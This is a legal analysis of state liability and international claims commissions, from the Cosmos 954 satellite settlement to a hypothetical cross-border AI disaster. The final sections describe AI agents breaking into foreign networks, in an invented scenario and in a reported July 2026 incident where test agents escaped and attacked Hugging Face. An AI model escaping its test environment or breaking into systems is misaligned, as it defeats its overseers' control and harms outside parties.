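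In its statement of claim, Canada relied on Article II by name, quoted Article XII on compensation, and reserved its rights in case of a Commission, although Pietkiewicz writes that it did not file the claim under any particular legal norm. Under the Convention, governments are also supposed to try diplomacy first. Pietkiewicz therefore goes too far in concluding that the two countries settled the matter politically because the Protocol does not state its legal basis, and in suggesting that the Convention's provisions "are dead". Pietkiewicz is more convincing in pointing out that the settlement left every legal question unanswered.

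### Whether half was a poor result

Canada received 50% of its claim and 21% of its costs. Critics have taken the 50% figure as evidence that compensation under the Convention is often inadequate. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* calls this "an oversimplification" and lists other considerations behind the settlement: earlier lump-sum settlements, whether prolonging the talks was desirable, and politics. It does not explain how much each one influenced the settlement.

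The sums support part of this defence. Canada failed to recover about C$11 million, but it never asked for C$7.9 million of that. It lost the other C$3 million in the negotiations.

Canada also had a real chance of losing before a Commission, because Cosmos 954 had hurt nobody and hit no buildings. Canada argued that the radioactive debris had damaged property by making part of its territory unfit for use. According to Pietkiewicz, the Soviet Union had already told Canada in May 1978 that radiation levels would generally be safe for the population and that it would have called off such a search on its own soil.

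Even Farand, who worked for the claimant, conceded that the Convention might not cover the cost of preventing and limiting damage. During the treaty negotiations, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain opposed compensation for indirect damage, while Japan and Italy favoured it. The final text neither includes nor excludes indirect damage.

Schwartz and Berlin defend Canada's position with an imaginary case. An army practising mine-laying strays across a border and afterwards cannot say where it left any mines. The neighbouring country searches the whole area and finds only a few. Until the search is over, nobody can safely farm or cross any of the land, so all of it has lost value, and the cost of the search is the cost of restoring that value. Schwartz and Berlin would make the first country pay even if the searchers found no mines.

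This answer is convincing for the first weeks after the crash, when nobody knew where the reactor had landed, but less so for the summer, when the searchers were partly checking that earlier work in inhabited areas had succeeded. The second period accounted for 27% of the claim, and a Commission might have reduced that amount.

The Soviet Union could also dispute the amount by arguing that its own specialists would have found the debris more cheaply if Canada had let them come. It could argue, too, that Canada and the United States had searched so thoroughly because they wanted to study a secret military satellite. Schwartz and Berlin agree that Canada could not have claimed for intelligence work, but they found no sign that a substantial part of the costs had been for that purpose.

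Given these risks, Canada's decision to accept C$3 million was defensible. But the comparison with earlier lump sums should not reassure future claimants much. They will not get the "full and equitable measure of compensation" promised in the Convention's preamble if governments routinely accept half because earlier governments did.

### Why nobody has asked for a Commission

Space debris rarely does much harm. Schwartz and Berlin cite a July 1979 newspaper count of at least 45 cases in which one country's fragments had been found in another. The only known casualty was a Cuban cow, killed by an American rocket before the Convention existed. Students marched on the US embassy in Havana to demand compensation, but Schwartz and Berlin found no mention of an official claim.

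Two days after that count appeared, the American space station Skylab scattered tons of debris across the Australian desert. NASA's chief lawyer had promised that the United States would pay anyone who could show that Skylab had caused their damage. Nobody reported any damage, and Australia made no claim. Another Soviet reactor satellite, Cosmos 1402, came down over the Atlantic in February 1983 and injured no one.

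This explains most of the record, but not all of it. In 2009 the defunct Russian satellite Cosmos 2251 collided with and destroyed Iridium 33, a working American satellite. Von der Dunk (2009), in *Too-Close Encounters of the Third-Party Kind*, saw this as the first real opportunity since Cosmos 954 for a government to invoke the Convention officially, but no claim followed. The loss was serious, but the claimant has to prove fault for a collision in orbit, so a weak case may have discouraged the United States more than anything about the Commission did.

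Launching States may also pay victims without a formal claim. Christol notes that American law let NASA itself settle certain claims of up to $25,000. That would often be enough to repair a dented roof, and neither side would have a reason to involve an embassy. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because nobody keeps a public list of such payments. It is also much less plausible for a loss of several million dollars.

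Fear of offending a superpower did not deter Canada from making a claim against the Soviet Union during the Cold War. But Canada was a NATO member with little to lose by offending Moscow, so its experience is a poor guide to what a country that relies on the launching State would do. Mexico, whose trade depends heavily on the United States, had presented no claim over the rocket debris on its coast by early December 2026.

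Taking a claim to a Commission has added political drawbacks because the award is public. Both states would have faced them over Cosmos 954. The Soviet Union would have had to discuss a military reactor in front of outsiders, and Canada might have had to answer questions about what the Americans who helped it had learned from the debris.

A claimant has little reason to pay for a Commission whose recommendation the other side can ignore. Suppose Canada was sure that a Commission would recommend the full C$6.03 million. Leaving aside costs and delay, requesting one would have been better than accepting C$3 million only if Canada thought the Soviet Union was more than about 50% likely to pay in full (3 ÷ 6.03). If Canada expected a recommendation of C$4 million, that chance would have had to be above 75%. Canada has not published its own estimates, so these figures are only illustrative, but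 they show why a claimant with a doubtful case and a reluctant opponent might settle for half. If the Soviet Union had declared that it would accept a Commission's decision as binding, Canada could have held out for more.

**Bargaining under the threat of a Commission.** The threat of a Commission can push states to settle even if none is ever convened, as the threat of a trial does in most lawsuits. Writing before the settlement, Farand expected the Soviet Union's dislike of judgment by outsiders to bring an agreement sooner. The timing fits that expectation. After a year with little response, Soviet negotiators met with Canada in the last weeks before Canada could request a Commission.

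The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to avoid a published ruling. According to Pietkiewicz, it resumed launches of the same type of satellite in April 1980, between the first and second negotiating sessions. An award that treated search costs as damage would have set a precedent for what it owed if another reactor fell. It avoided that precedent by settling for C$3 million with no mention of liability.

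The evidence for this explanation is limited. Farand's article shows what a Canadian official hoped would persuade the Soviet Union to settle, but nobody has published Soviet records showing why it did. The talks went on for more than a year after Canada could have requested a Commission, which suggests that Moscow was not in a great hurry to prevent one.

The last two explanations are hard to reconcile, because the less an award is worth, the less a launching State should fear it. Both can be true only if the launching State minds the publicity or the precedent more than the money. The Soviet Union may have done so in 1980, but a government used to public criticism of its rockets might not.

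### Why disuse proves so little

The number of Commissions convened cannot, alone, show how well the treaty protects victims. Suppose that falling debris causes serious damage in ten countries over fifty years. There would be no Commissions if all ten launching States paid in full because they did not want a Commission to examine the case. There would also be none if all ten injured governments gave up because they expected a Commission's award to be ignored.

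To tell them apart, we would need to know how many accidents caused losses that the Convention covers, how much the launching States paid, and how many governments considered a claim and dropped it. Only the first is even partly public. The Cosmos 954 settlement does not help much, because payment of half a disputed claim might result from a moderately effective threat in a strong case, or from no threat at all if the other State wanted to end an embarrassment cheaply.

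Canada's claim is only one case, but it shows that a state can use the Convention against a hostile superpower and be paid, so the procedure can be useful even without a binding award. It also shows that a claimant with good evidence and absolute liability on its side may recover only half of what it asks for.

The Cosmos 954 claim is much less useful for predicting what would happen to other claimants, because Canada had unusual advantages. The United States had tracked the satellite's descent, one fragment carried Cyrillic lettering, and Soviet officials admitted that the debris was theirs. Most importantly, Canada could afford to spend C$14 million first and ask for part of it back later. A poorer country might have been unable to search, and would then have had no debris to identify or search expenses to claim.

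## Claims bodies that did decide, and what they had

No Claims Commission has ever sat under the Liability Convention, but governments have often set up other bodies to decide what one country owes for harm to another's people. Giorgetti, Kliuchkovsky and Pearsall count more than 400 such bodies since 1794 in *Launching an International Claims Commission for Ukraine* (2022). Iraq paid $52.4 billion under a system the UN Security Council imposed on it, while Ethiopia and Eritrea paid nothing, though both had promised to obey binding awards.

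### Fumes from a Canadian smelter

By 1925, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, was drifting across the border and damaging farms and forest in Washington State. A farmer named Stroh made the first formal complaint in 1926. The smelter's owner investigated, accepted that its fumes were doing harm, and paid some farmers over about two years. In August 1928 the neighbours formed an association whose members could not settle without its board's consent, and the individual settlements stopped. The arbitrators who later heard the case recount this history in their 1938 decision, reprinted in the United Nations' *Trail smelter case* (2006).

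The United States first raised the fumes with Canada in June 1927. The two governments then asked the International Joint Commission, a standing body under their 1909 treaty on boundary waters, to investigate and make recommendations, which was all it had the power to do. In February 1931 its members unanimously put all the damage up to 1 January 1932 at $350,000. They wanted the US Treasury to hold the money in trust while an administrator distributed it to the victims, according to the United Nations' *Injury to property in the State of Washington* (2012). The sum covered only private losses and damage to one county's property, because the United States had withdrawn its claim for federal land.

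Canada's response is some evidence of how a government might treat a Claims Commission's award, which is also only a recommendation under Article XIX. Canada accepted the recommended $350,000, but slowly. In a treaty signed in April 1935, it agreed to have the money paid within three months of ratification, which made it due by 3 November 1935, four years and eight months after the recommendation. The treaty made the money payable to the US Treasury and omitted the plan for dividing it among the victims.

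The same treaty created a three-member tribunal to "finally decide" whether the smelter had caused more damage since 1932, and both governments agreed to carry out its decision. In 1938 the tribunal ordered Canada to pay another $78,000 for the years to 1937, according to a case summary by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. In March 1941 it found no further damage and imposed controls on the smelter. Canada owed $428,000 in total, and the case had taken nearly 14 years since the United States first raised it.

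The arbitrators had powers that a Claims Commission lacks. They could take evidence on oath, and their investigators could enter any property where someone claimed damage. If no two members agreed, the chairman decided alone. Canada also accepted American law as a guide. Thirty years later, disagreement over which law to apply became one of the main obstacles to the Liability Convention.

The Trail Smelter tribunal held that the money the United States spent investigating the fumes was not part of the damage. The Soviet Union could have argued the same about the search costs in Canada's claim over Cosmos 954. Canada could have replied that finding reactor fuel removes a danger, whereas measuring fumes does not.

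The arbitrators used the farmers' losses only to help measure what Canada owed the United States. They explained that they were not ruling on individuals' claims, even ones that a government presented for them. Nearly all the harm was to private people, so this is the same legal fiction as in *Mavrommatis*.

### Iranian money held in reserve

The 1981 deal that freed the American hostages in Tehran and ended lawsuits such as Dames & Moore's also created the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal. Nationals of either country could claim against the other's government over debts, contracts and lost property, and the two governments could bring certain claims against each other. Private claimants had until 19 January 1982 to file. The Tribunal counts about 1,000 claims for $250,000 or more and 2,800 for smaller sums. The US Department of State's *Iran-U.S. Claims Tribunal* gives a higher figure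 of about 4,700 private American claims and puts the resulting awards at more than $2.5 billion.

Both governments had agreed to be bound by the decisions and had settled where the money would come from. The United States had frozen some $12 billion in Iranian assets during the crisis. As part of the deal, Iran placed $1 billion in a security account to pay successful claimants and promised to keep at least $500 million there until it had satisfied every award against it, according to Giorgetti and colleagues. An American company that won its case could therefore be paid from the account without having to persuade Iran to pay. The governments later argued about whether Iran had to top up the account, but by then the account had removed most of the usual risk of default.

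People with small claims did less well. They had filed through the State Department, and their cases were still pending in May 1990, when Iran settled all of them for a lump sum. An American agency then divided the money, making 1,066 awards, and closed the programme in February 1995, thirteen years after the filing deadline, according to the US Department of Justice's *Final Report on the Iran Claims Program* (2014). The awards came to about $41.6 million in principal and $45 million in interest. The fund covered all the principal but only 35% of the interest, as the US Department of Justice's *Completed Programs* shows, so claimants received about two-thirds of what the agency had awarded them.

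Claims between the governments of the United States and Iran have taken longest. In 2016 the United States settled one by agreeing to return money that Iran had paid into an account for military equipment, with $1.3 billion in interest. *The Recent Settlement at the Iran-United States Claims Tribunal* (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2016) reports that some critics thought the payment looked like a ransom because it came so soon after Iran released several prisoners. *The Latest Award from the Iran–United States Claims Tribunal* (Schwebel and Teitelbaum, 2017) counts more than 3,900 completed cases but notes that several very large claims between the governments remained. The tribunal was still issuing awards in some of them in March 2020.

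### Iraqi oil and 2.7 million claims

The Security Council created the UN Compensation Commission in 1991, after a coalition of states drove Iraq out of Kuwait. The Council's resolution bound every UN member, so the process did not depend on Iraq's goodwill. Individuals, companies, governments and international organisations filed about 2.7 million claims for $352.5 billion. The Commission upheld about 1.5 million of them and awarded $52.4 billion, or 15% of the amount sought, according to UN Geneva's *Iraq makes final reparation payment to Kuwait for 1990 invasion* (2022).

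The Commission had 2.7 million claims, too many to hear one by one, so it sorted them into categories and gave priority to people who had fled Kuwait. Many of them received fixed and fairly modest sums without a detailed inquiry into their individual losses. The Commission finished reviewing claims in 2005, according to UN Geneva's *United Nations Compensation Commission pays out final compensation* (2022), and made the last payment on 13 January 2022, more than thirty years after the invasion.

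The money came from Iraq's oil exports. The fund took 30% of the proceeds at first and 3% by the end, according to Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet. Until 2003 most of the money came through the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, under which Iraq sold oil subject to UN controls (UN News' *Nearly $1 billion paid out by UN reparations panel*). The Iraqi government therefore had little opportunity to withhold compensation it disliked. The arrangement worked but was harsh on ordinary Iraqis, whose country kept paying for Saddam Hussein's invasion for almost two decades after he lost power.

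*International Claims Commissions*, Yarik Kryvoi's essay for the British Institute of International and Comparative Law, praises mass-claims bodies because individuals need not rely on their own governments to make claims or hand over the money. This is only partly true of the Compensation Commission, which sent its payments through more than 100 governments and international organisations, according to UN News' *UN panel pays out over $1 billion in reparations for Iraq's invasion*. But its awards were for specific recipients, which by Edwin Parker's reasoning made the money hard for governments to keep.

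### Binding awards that nobody paid

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a border war from 1998 to 2000. Their December 2000 peace agreement set up a five-member commission to decide their claims against each other "through binding arbitration", in the words of the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission Renders Final Awards on Damages* (2009). Only the two governments could file claims. They could do so for their own injuries or on behalf of individual nationals, according to a case summary by IHRDA, an African human rights institute.

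The Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission offered a mass-claims process with fixed amounts for different groups of victims, but the two governments did not use it. The commission therefore had to set an amount for each kind of violation from patchy evidence, and accepted that this might involve "guesswork". It rejected Ethiopia's demand for billions of dollars for the suffering of more than a million people because it would not compensate huge numbers of hypothetical victims (Matheson 2009, *Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission*).

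The commission resolved 47 claims in less than nine years. On 17 August 2009 it awarded Ethiopia $174,036,520. It awarded Eritrea $161,455,000 for its own claims and $2,065,865 for those of individuals, according to the Embassy of Ethiopia in London. JURIST's *International arbitration commission splits Ethiopia-Eritrea border war damages* (2009) reported that the commissioners were confident both governments would pay promptly. Eritrea accepted the result "without any equivocation". Ethiopia thought its award was too small but intended to collect it. According to Giorgetti and colleagues, neither side ever paid.

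Both governments had agreed to be bound, and neither disputed that the awards were final, but there was no fund to pay them from. Matheson had warned in 2009 that payment would depend on the willingness and ability of two very poor governments. They are an imperfect guide to launching States, most of which could easily afford $174 million. But without a fund, a rich government could also withhold payment.

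The two totals also nearly cancelled out. If both governments had paid, Ethiopia would have been only about $10.5 million better off, so neither had much reason to press the other. But offsetting the awards would not compensate individual victims, such as an Ethiopian whose house Eritrean soldiers had destroyed.

An American appeals court had foreseen this problem when an Eritrean named Nemariam sued Ethiopia. The judges considered the commission an inadequate substitute for a court because it could not make an award directly to her, and Eritrea could offset her claim against Ethiopia's claims.

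### The commission for Ukraine

European governments have begun setting up a claims body for Ukraine without the consent of Russia, the state they expect to pay. Thirty-four states and the European Union signed the convention establishing it on 16 December 2025, the day it opened for signature. By 6 October 2026 the convention had 41 signatories, according to the Council of Europe's *Convention establishing an International Claims Commission for Ukraine*. Ten states and the EU had ratified it.

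To enter into force, the convention needs 25 ratifications and enough money from its members to support the commission's initial work. In October it was 14 ratifications short. ZMINA's *Agreement on Compensation Commission for Ukraine ratified by only 10* (2026) reported that about ten more countries had told Ukraine they would ratify soon. Even if all of them do, the total will be only about 21.

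People, companies, the Ukrainian state and its local authorities will be able to claim. The commission will take over a separate register that has already collected more than 150,000 claims. Panels of independent experts will then decide what Russia owes for each loss. If Russia joined, it would have to pay the commission's running costs. Until then, the members will pay them through annual and voluntary contributions, including €1 million from the EU for setting the commission up (Just Security's *International Compensation Mechanism Ukraine Update* (2026)).

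No fund yet exists to pay the awards. The Council of Europe describes a compensation fund as a future third step, and interested governments are still looking for sources of money. The Security Council cannot repeat what it did with Iraq, because Russia has a veto. Giorgetti and colleagues, who were advising Ukraine, proposed in 2022 that the member states finance a fund from the Russian assets they had frozen. Völkerrechtsblog's *Designed for Justice Dependent on Politics* argues that the commission's success will depend more on political will, enforcement and funding than on its design. The Eritrean and Ethiopian awards support that view.

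### Which features go with payment

| Body | Did the paying state agree to binding decisions? | Money secured in advance | Outside pressure to pay | Mass-claims methods | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trail Smelter tribunal | Yes, after the damage | No, but the treaty fixed the first $350,000 | None | No | Canada owed $428,000 |
| Iran-United States Tribunal | Yes | $1 billion account | American freeze on Iranian assets | Lump sum for small claims | Account available for awards against Iran |
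| UN Compensation Commission | Not required | Share of oil exports | Security Council | Yes | $52.4 billion paid in full |
| Eritrea-Ethiopia Commission | Yes | None | None once the awards were made | Offered but unused | Nothing paid |
| Ukraine commission | No | None yet | No fund to draw on yet | Not yet in operation | No decisions yet |
| Liability Convention's Claims Commission | Only if both sides choose to | None | None | None provided | Never convened |

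Payment is most clearly linked to having a fund, or some other money outside the debtor's control. Iran and Iraq both lost control of large sums before the claims bodies had made most of their decisions, so paying an award required no new decision by a reluctant finance ministry. Eritrea and Ethiopia each had to pay a recent enemy from their own budgets.

Prior consent is a much poorer guide to whether a state will pay. Iraq paid without having signed an arbitration agreement, while Eritrea and Ethiopia signed one and then failed to honour it. Consent still matters where nobody can force the debtor state to take part, because without it there may be no decision. Canada could have refused to arbitrate over the smelter, and the United States had no court that could make it appear.

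Both funds depended on outside pressure, so it is hard to separate the effect of having a fund from the effect of the pressure. Iran agreed to the security account while the United States was holding Iranian money, and the Security Council could take part of Iraq's oil revenue because Iraq had just lost a war. These two cases cannot show whether a fund that a government set up voluntarily would work equally well. It probably would while the money lasted, but a government under no pressure could stop refilling it.

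Mass-claims methods affect how many people get a decision and how quickly, but they do not provide the money to pay awards. The UN Compensation Commission reviewed 2.7 million claims in about 14 years, while the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission needed more than eight years for 47 claims, although these were far more complex. Successful claimants at the UN Compensation Commission could still wait many years for the oil revenue that funded its awards. Standard sums for common injuries would save a great deal of time if a launching State had scattered fuel over a city, but they would be unnecessary if a falling tank had hurt three people.

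### Whether an accident gives the victim enough leverage

Most of these bodies followed a war or a complete break in relations. In 1981 Iran held American hostages and the United States held Iranian money, so each had leverage over the other. Giorgetti and colleagues describe claims commissions as a response to exceptional circumstances. A country hit by falling debris would normally have no such leverage over the launching State, nor would a country whose hospitals had failed because of a foreign AI system.

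Trail Smelter is evidence against part of this objection. The damage came from a private company's ordinary business in peacetime, and the United States froze no Canadian assets. Canada still agreed to pay a sum that had at first been only a recommendation, and to let a tribunal decide the rest. The two countries also already had a standing commission to investigate the facts, so they did not have to negotiate a new procedure during the dispute.

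But the United States had some advantages that the victim of a single accident would lack. The smelter kept running, so the complaint would persist until Canada dealt with it, whereas a launching State can hope that an accident will be forgotten. The source of the fumes was also obvious, and the company had admitted causing harm before the governments became involved. Canada had another reason to cooperate, because as a neighbour it might one day need the same help with American pollution.

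The Cosmos 954 claim had a known source but almost none of the other features, yet the Soviet Union took much less time to settle than Canada took to promise payment for the smelter damage. Neither government faced a bill large enough to strain its budget.

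## What an injured state could do today after a cross-border AI disaster

Suppose a company in State A, the host state, runs thousands of AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks with little human direction). The agents break into networks in State B and disable hospitals and payment systems for several days. Forty people die, losses total €2 billion, and 3 million people are affected. About 300,000 of them have accounts with the company, and the rest have never dealt with it. State B's government bears €300 million of the loss, mostly for restoring public hospitals. These figures are invented.

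The 1972 Convention makes a launching State liable for damage on the ground even if it did nothing wrong, but no treaty does the same for a host state when AI causes harm. State B must therefore either show that State A broke an international obligation or pursue the company.

### Finding a breach by State A

State A is not responsible for the company's conduct just because the company is based there. According to Buchan's *Cyberspace, Non-State Actors and the Obligation to Prevent Transboundary Harm* (2016), a private group's cyberattack counts as a state's own act only if the state had "effective control" over the operation. State B might meet that test if State A's armed forces had directed the agents, but not if the company was pursuing its own business. If the armed forces had directed them, Marques, who wrote in March 2026 about governments' own use of AI in cyber operations, would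 hold State A responsible for any consequences it could reasonably have foreseen, even unintended ones.

State B can instead blame State A for failing to stop harm from its territory. The leading authority is the 1949 *Corfu Channel* case, which arose after two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice could not establish that Albania had laid the mines, but found that it must have known about them and should have warned the ships.

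Buchan divides this duty into two parts. A state must have laws and institutions capable of preventing and punishing harmful conduct online, although it has wide discretion over their content. It must also use them with due diligence, by taking reasonable steps once it knows, or ought to know, of a threat from its networks. A state that takes such steps but fails to prevent the harm has not broken the second part. What counts as reasonable depends partly on a state's resources, so a rich country with a large AI industry would be held to a higher standard.

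Buchan wrote about hackers who mean harm, but the company in State A did not mean to kill anyone. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* extends the duty to malfunctions as well as misuse, and to harm to companies and individuals abroad. But it says the duty is only "arguably" part of international law, and warns that states are usually responsible for foreseeable harm, while agents can behave unpredictably.

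State B's strongest evidence may therefore come from the days of the attack. State A could say that nobody foresaw the attack before it began, but it knows about the attack once State B's foreign ministry has sent a written warning identifying the company. If State A's officials then take two days to contact the company while hospitals are still failing, State B can point to a specific omission. For the period before the warning, State B would need evidence that regulators had learned of earlier escapes and done nothing.

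### The right to life

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, base a duty to regulate AI on the right to life, which binds states through human rights treaties and customary law. Their main concern is human extinction, but several steps of their argument would help State B. The threat need not come from a person, since the European Court of Human Rights has required states to protect people from natural disasters. It also need not be imminent, since the UN Human Rights Committee, in a case against Australia, considered a danger to life from rising seas 10 to 15 years away.

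Druzin and colleagues also rely on the precautionary principle, under which a state should act against a serious danger without waiting for scientific certainty. They need it because nobody can prove that AI threatens humanity's survival. State B's case is easier in this respect, because AI agents had already broken into other people's computers by 2026.

The argument is weakest on whether the duty extends to people in other countries. Druzin and colleagues think it "clearly" covers threats to them, and cite a 2017 opinion of the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The European Court took a narrower view in *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), when young people in Portugal complained about greenhouse gases from 32 other countries. It held that being affected by a country's emissions did not by itself place the applicants under that country's jurisdiction. A European host state would cite that decision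 against State B.

The right to life also covers only part of the damage. It could support a claim for the 40 deaths, but it would do little for a shop that could not take card payments.

### What the climate opinion adds

In its July 2025 advisory opinion, *Obligations of States in respect of Climate Change*, the International Court of Justice held unanimously that customary law requires states to use due diligence to prevent significant harm to the climate system. The court described this standard as stringent and accepted that a state can breach its duty by failing to regulate private companies. The factors it considered include the available science, the state's capabilities and whether the state assessed the risks beforehand.

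State B could argue that the same standard applies to a company's agents. State A would reply that the opinion concerns the environment and, like all advisory opinions, is not binding. Both points are correct, but the duty in *Corfu Channel* did not concern the environment. State B could therefore rely on *Corfu Channel* for the duty itself and use the opinion to show what diligence involves.

The judges also said that a state can be responsible for a breach even if no one proves that the breach caused damage. But to receive compensation, the injured state must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the loss. The judges accepted that this link is harder to establish for climate change than for local pollution, but not impossible.

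State B's task is much easier than a climate claimant's in one respect. Almost every country emits greenhouse gases, whereas State B might be able to use the company's records to trace the whole attack to one set of agents. But State B must also connect the loss to what State A failed to do. This requires judging what would otherwise have happened, such as whether independent testing would have found the problem if State A had required it. That can be difficult to prove. In the *Bosnian Genocide* case of 2007, the Court found that Serbia had failed in its duty to try to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but awarded no compensation because it could not conclude that Serbia's efforts would have averted it.

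Buchan points out that a state in this position is liable for failing to prevent the act, not for the act itself, which may reduce what it owes, but not automatically. Albania's fault was a failure to warn, yet the Court ordered it to pay in full for the ships and the dead and injured sailors, because a warning would have kept the ships away from the mines. State A's delay after State B's warning would be similar. If the agents shut down the last 20 hospitals while officials hesitated, State B could claim for those hospitals with some confidence, but its claim for the first 20 would be much weaker.

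### Customers and bystanders

State B can claim its own €300 million directly. The other €1.7 billion is mostly private loss, which State B would have to claim on the victims' behalf, and State A could object that the victims had not first sought compensation in State A's courts.

The 2.7 million bystanders probably have a good argument that they need not sue in State A's courts first, because they had no relevant connection with State A before the attack, though the exception for such victims is not firmly established. The 300,000 customers have a weaker argument, because many will have accepted terms of service that require disputes to go to State A's courts, and State A could argue that they took the risk of having to sue there.

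No international tribunal has decided what such terms mean for an espoused claim, so the answer has to come from the purpose of the rule. A customer who used the company's chatbot to write letters, and whose father died when a hospital's computers failed, should count as a bystander, because the injury had nothing to do with the account. A small business that let the company's agents manage its payments, and lost money through them, accepted a closer connection. If the terms allow customers to sue at home, State A would find it hard to argue that they had agreed to use its courts. Terms that require private arbitration are harder to classify, because an arbitrator is not part of State A's legal system.

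State B should therefore keep the claim for its own losses separate from the bystanders' claims and the business customers' claims. Its own losses are 15% of the total, so a tribunal might treat a combined claim as mainly private and apply the local-remedies rule to all of it. Meanwhile, some business customers could bring test cases in State A, as ELSI's trustee did in Italy.

### Looking for a court

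The International Court of Justice can hear State B's case only if State A has consented. A state can consent in advance by declaring that it accepts the Court's jurisdiction generally, known as compulsory jurisdiction, but this works only between states that have both made declarations. The United States and China, where most of the AI industry is based, have no such declarations in force.

| Possible host state | General acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction |
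|---|---|
| United States | None since it ended its acceptance in 1985–86 |
| China | None; in 1972 it refused to recognise a declaration made in China's name in 1946 |
| France | None since 1974 |
| Israel | None since it ended its acceptance in 1985–86 |
| South Korea, United Arab Emirates | None |
| United Kingdom, Canada, India | Yes, but not for disputes with other Commonwealth countries |
| Germany, Japan, Australia | Yes, with other exceptions |

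Switzerland could bring *Interhandel* only because the United States still accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in the 1950s. The United States withdrew that acceptance after Nicaragua sued it for supporting armed rebels. Some states that do accept the Court's jurisdiction, including Britain and Japan, exclude claims from countries that accepted it less than twelve months before suing. If State B accepted jurisdiction only after a disaster, it would have to wait a year to sue one of those states.

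A treaty can also give the Court jurisdiction over disputes about that treaty, but the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, does not. Druzin and colleagues describe it as the first binding international treaty on the risks of AI. Its Article 29 requires parties to settle disputes by negotiation or another peaceful method they choose, so it does not oblige State A to go before a judge. The convention also generally excludes research on systems not yet in use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. State B could argue that testing that shuts hospitals in another country falls within this exception.

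Druzin and colleagues see human rights bodies as a way around the shortage of courts. Whether this works depends on the host state. The United States has accepted that other countries may complain about it to the UN Human Rights Committee, but that procedure leads to conciliation and cannot produce an order to pay. Local remedies must also be exhausted first. China has signed the underlying treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but has not ratified it.

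State B could also ask the General Assembly to request an advisory opinion, as Vanuatu and its allies did on climate change. State A could not veto the request. The climate opinion took 28 months from request to delivery, about as long as the quickest Claims Commission. An opinion on AI would probably not set a sum for State B's losses and would mainly be useful in later negotiations.

A state that wins a binding judgment might still struggle to enforce it. Albania did not pay Britain for the ships damaged in the Corfu Channel until the 1990s. When Nicaragua asked the Security Council in 1986 to call for compliance with its judgment against the United States, the United States vetoed the resolution. State B could also suspend a trade concession as a countermeasure, but it would itself be in breach if State A had not broken international law.

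### Suing the company at home

Because State B would have little hope of a judgment against State A, its lawyers would probably consider suing the company early on. The company has the money and the records, and its home courts can order it to pay.

India tried this after gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal in December 1984 and killed thousands of people. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the firm that ran the plant. India's parliament gave the government the exclusive right to represent the victims, and the government sued Union Carbide in New York, arguing that India's own courts could not handle the case.

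In May 1986 Judge John Keenan dismissed the Bhopal case against Union Carbide because India was the more convenient place for a trial. The plant, most of the witnesses and nearly all the victims were there. He required Union Carbide to submit to the Indian courts and to agree in advance to satisfy their judgment, but an appeals court removed the second condition in 1987. India claimed about $3.3 billion and in 1989 settled for $470 million, about 14% of its claim. Victims spent decades trying to reopen the settlement, and India's Supreme Court rejected a final attempt in 2023.

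An AI company could make the same argument about convenience, since the hospitals and bereaved families are in State B. The argument would be less persuasive than in Bhopal, because the case would turn mainly on what the company's engineers knew, how they had tested the agents and why nobody stopped them, and the relevant witnesses and records are in State A. The company also ran the agents itself, whereas an Indian company operated the Bhopal plant. State B should still assume that it might lose this argument, and make sure its people can sue at home before their time limits expire.

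The home court may also exclude much of the loss. After a gas leak at Aliso Canyon drove thousands of Californians from their homes in 2015, local businesses sued for lost trade. In 2019 the California Supreme Court rejected negligence claims for purely financial loss, partly because such liability would be hard to limit. Under a similar rule in State A, the families of the 40 dead could sue, but shops that lost three days of card payments probably could not, and payment failures might account for most of the €2 billion.

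A federal statute lets American courts order people and companies in the United States to produce evidence for foreign proceedings. If the host state were the United States, State B could use this statute to ask for the agents' logs.

### State B's courts, fines and market

State B's own courts would be more sympathetic, and could probably apply State B's law because the damage happened there. If State B belonged to the European Union, it could also use a new directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026. The directive treats software as a product and makes its maker liable, even without fault, for deaths and injuries caused by defects. But it covers products that a company has put on the market or into service, so agents that escaped from an internal experiment might fall outside it. It also does not compensate businesses for lost trade.

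If the company has few assets in State B, the winners of a judgment there can collect little unless a court in State A enforces it. Ecuadorians who sued Texaco in New York over oil pollution had to start again in Ecuador, where they won a judgment of about $9.5 billion against its successor, Chevron. In 2014 an American judge found that their lawyers had obtained it by fraud and barred them from collecting it in the United States. State B's judges would need to run a trial that could withstand similar scrutiny in State A.

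Fines are even harder to collect abroad, because courts generally refuse to enforce another country's penalties. In practice, a company pays them because it wants to keep selling in the country that fined it. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can restrict or withdraw the model. A hypothetical company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. None of that money would go to the victims. The Act also generally doesn't cover testing before a model reaches the market.

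Market access may be State B's best bargaining tool. It could suspend the company's licence to sell until the company agreed to a compensation fund. If State A challenged the suspension under trade rules, State B could use the weaker version of the precautionary principle that Druzin and colleagues describe, which permits restrictions under scientific uncertainty but does not require them. They cite a World Trade Organization ruling on asbestos that allowed governments to rely on a respected minority of scientists. The threat works for the European Union, but a small country might lose more than the company, especially if its hospitals used the company's software.

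### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 agents built by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. About 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) of 16 July attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI system but did not identify whose it was. Five days later, OpenAI acknowledged that the system was its own.

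The harm was mostly to American businesses. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, although its founders are French. The agents gained access to five customer datasets, but the company found no evidence that they had tampered with public models. Fortune (2026) reported that on the way they used a badly secured connection belonging to a customer of Modal, another American company. Since the main victim and the company responsible were in the same country, Hugging Face did not need a government to espouse its claim.

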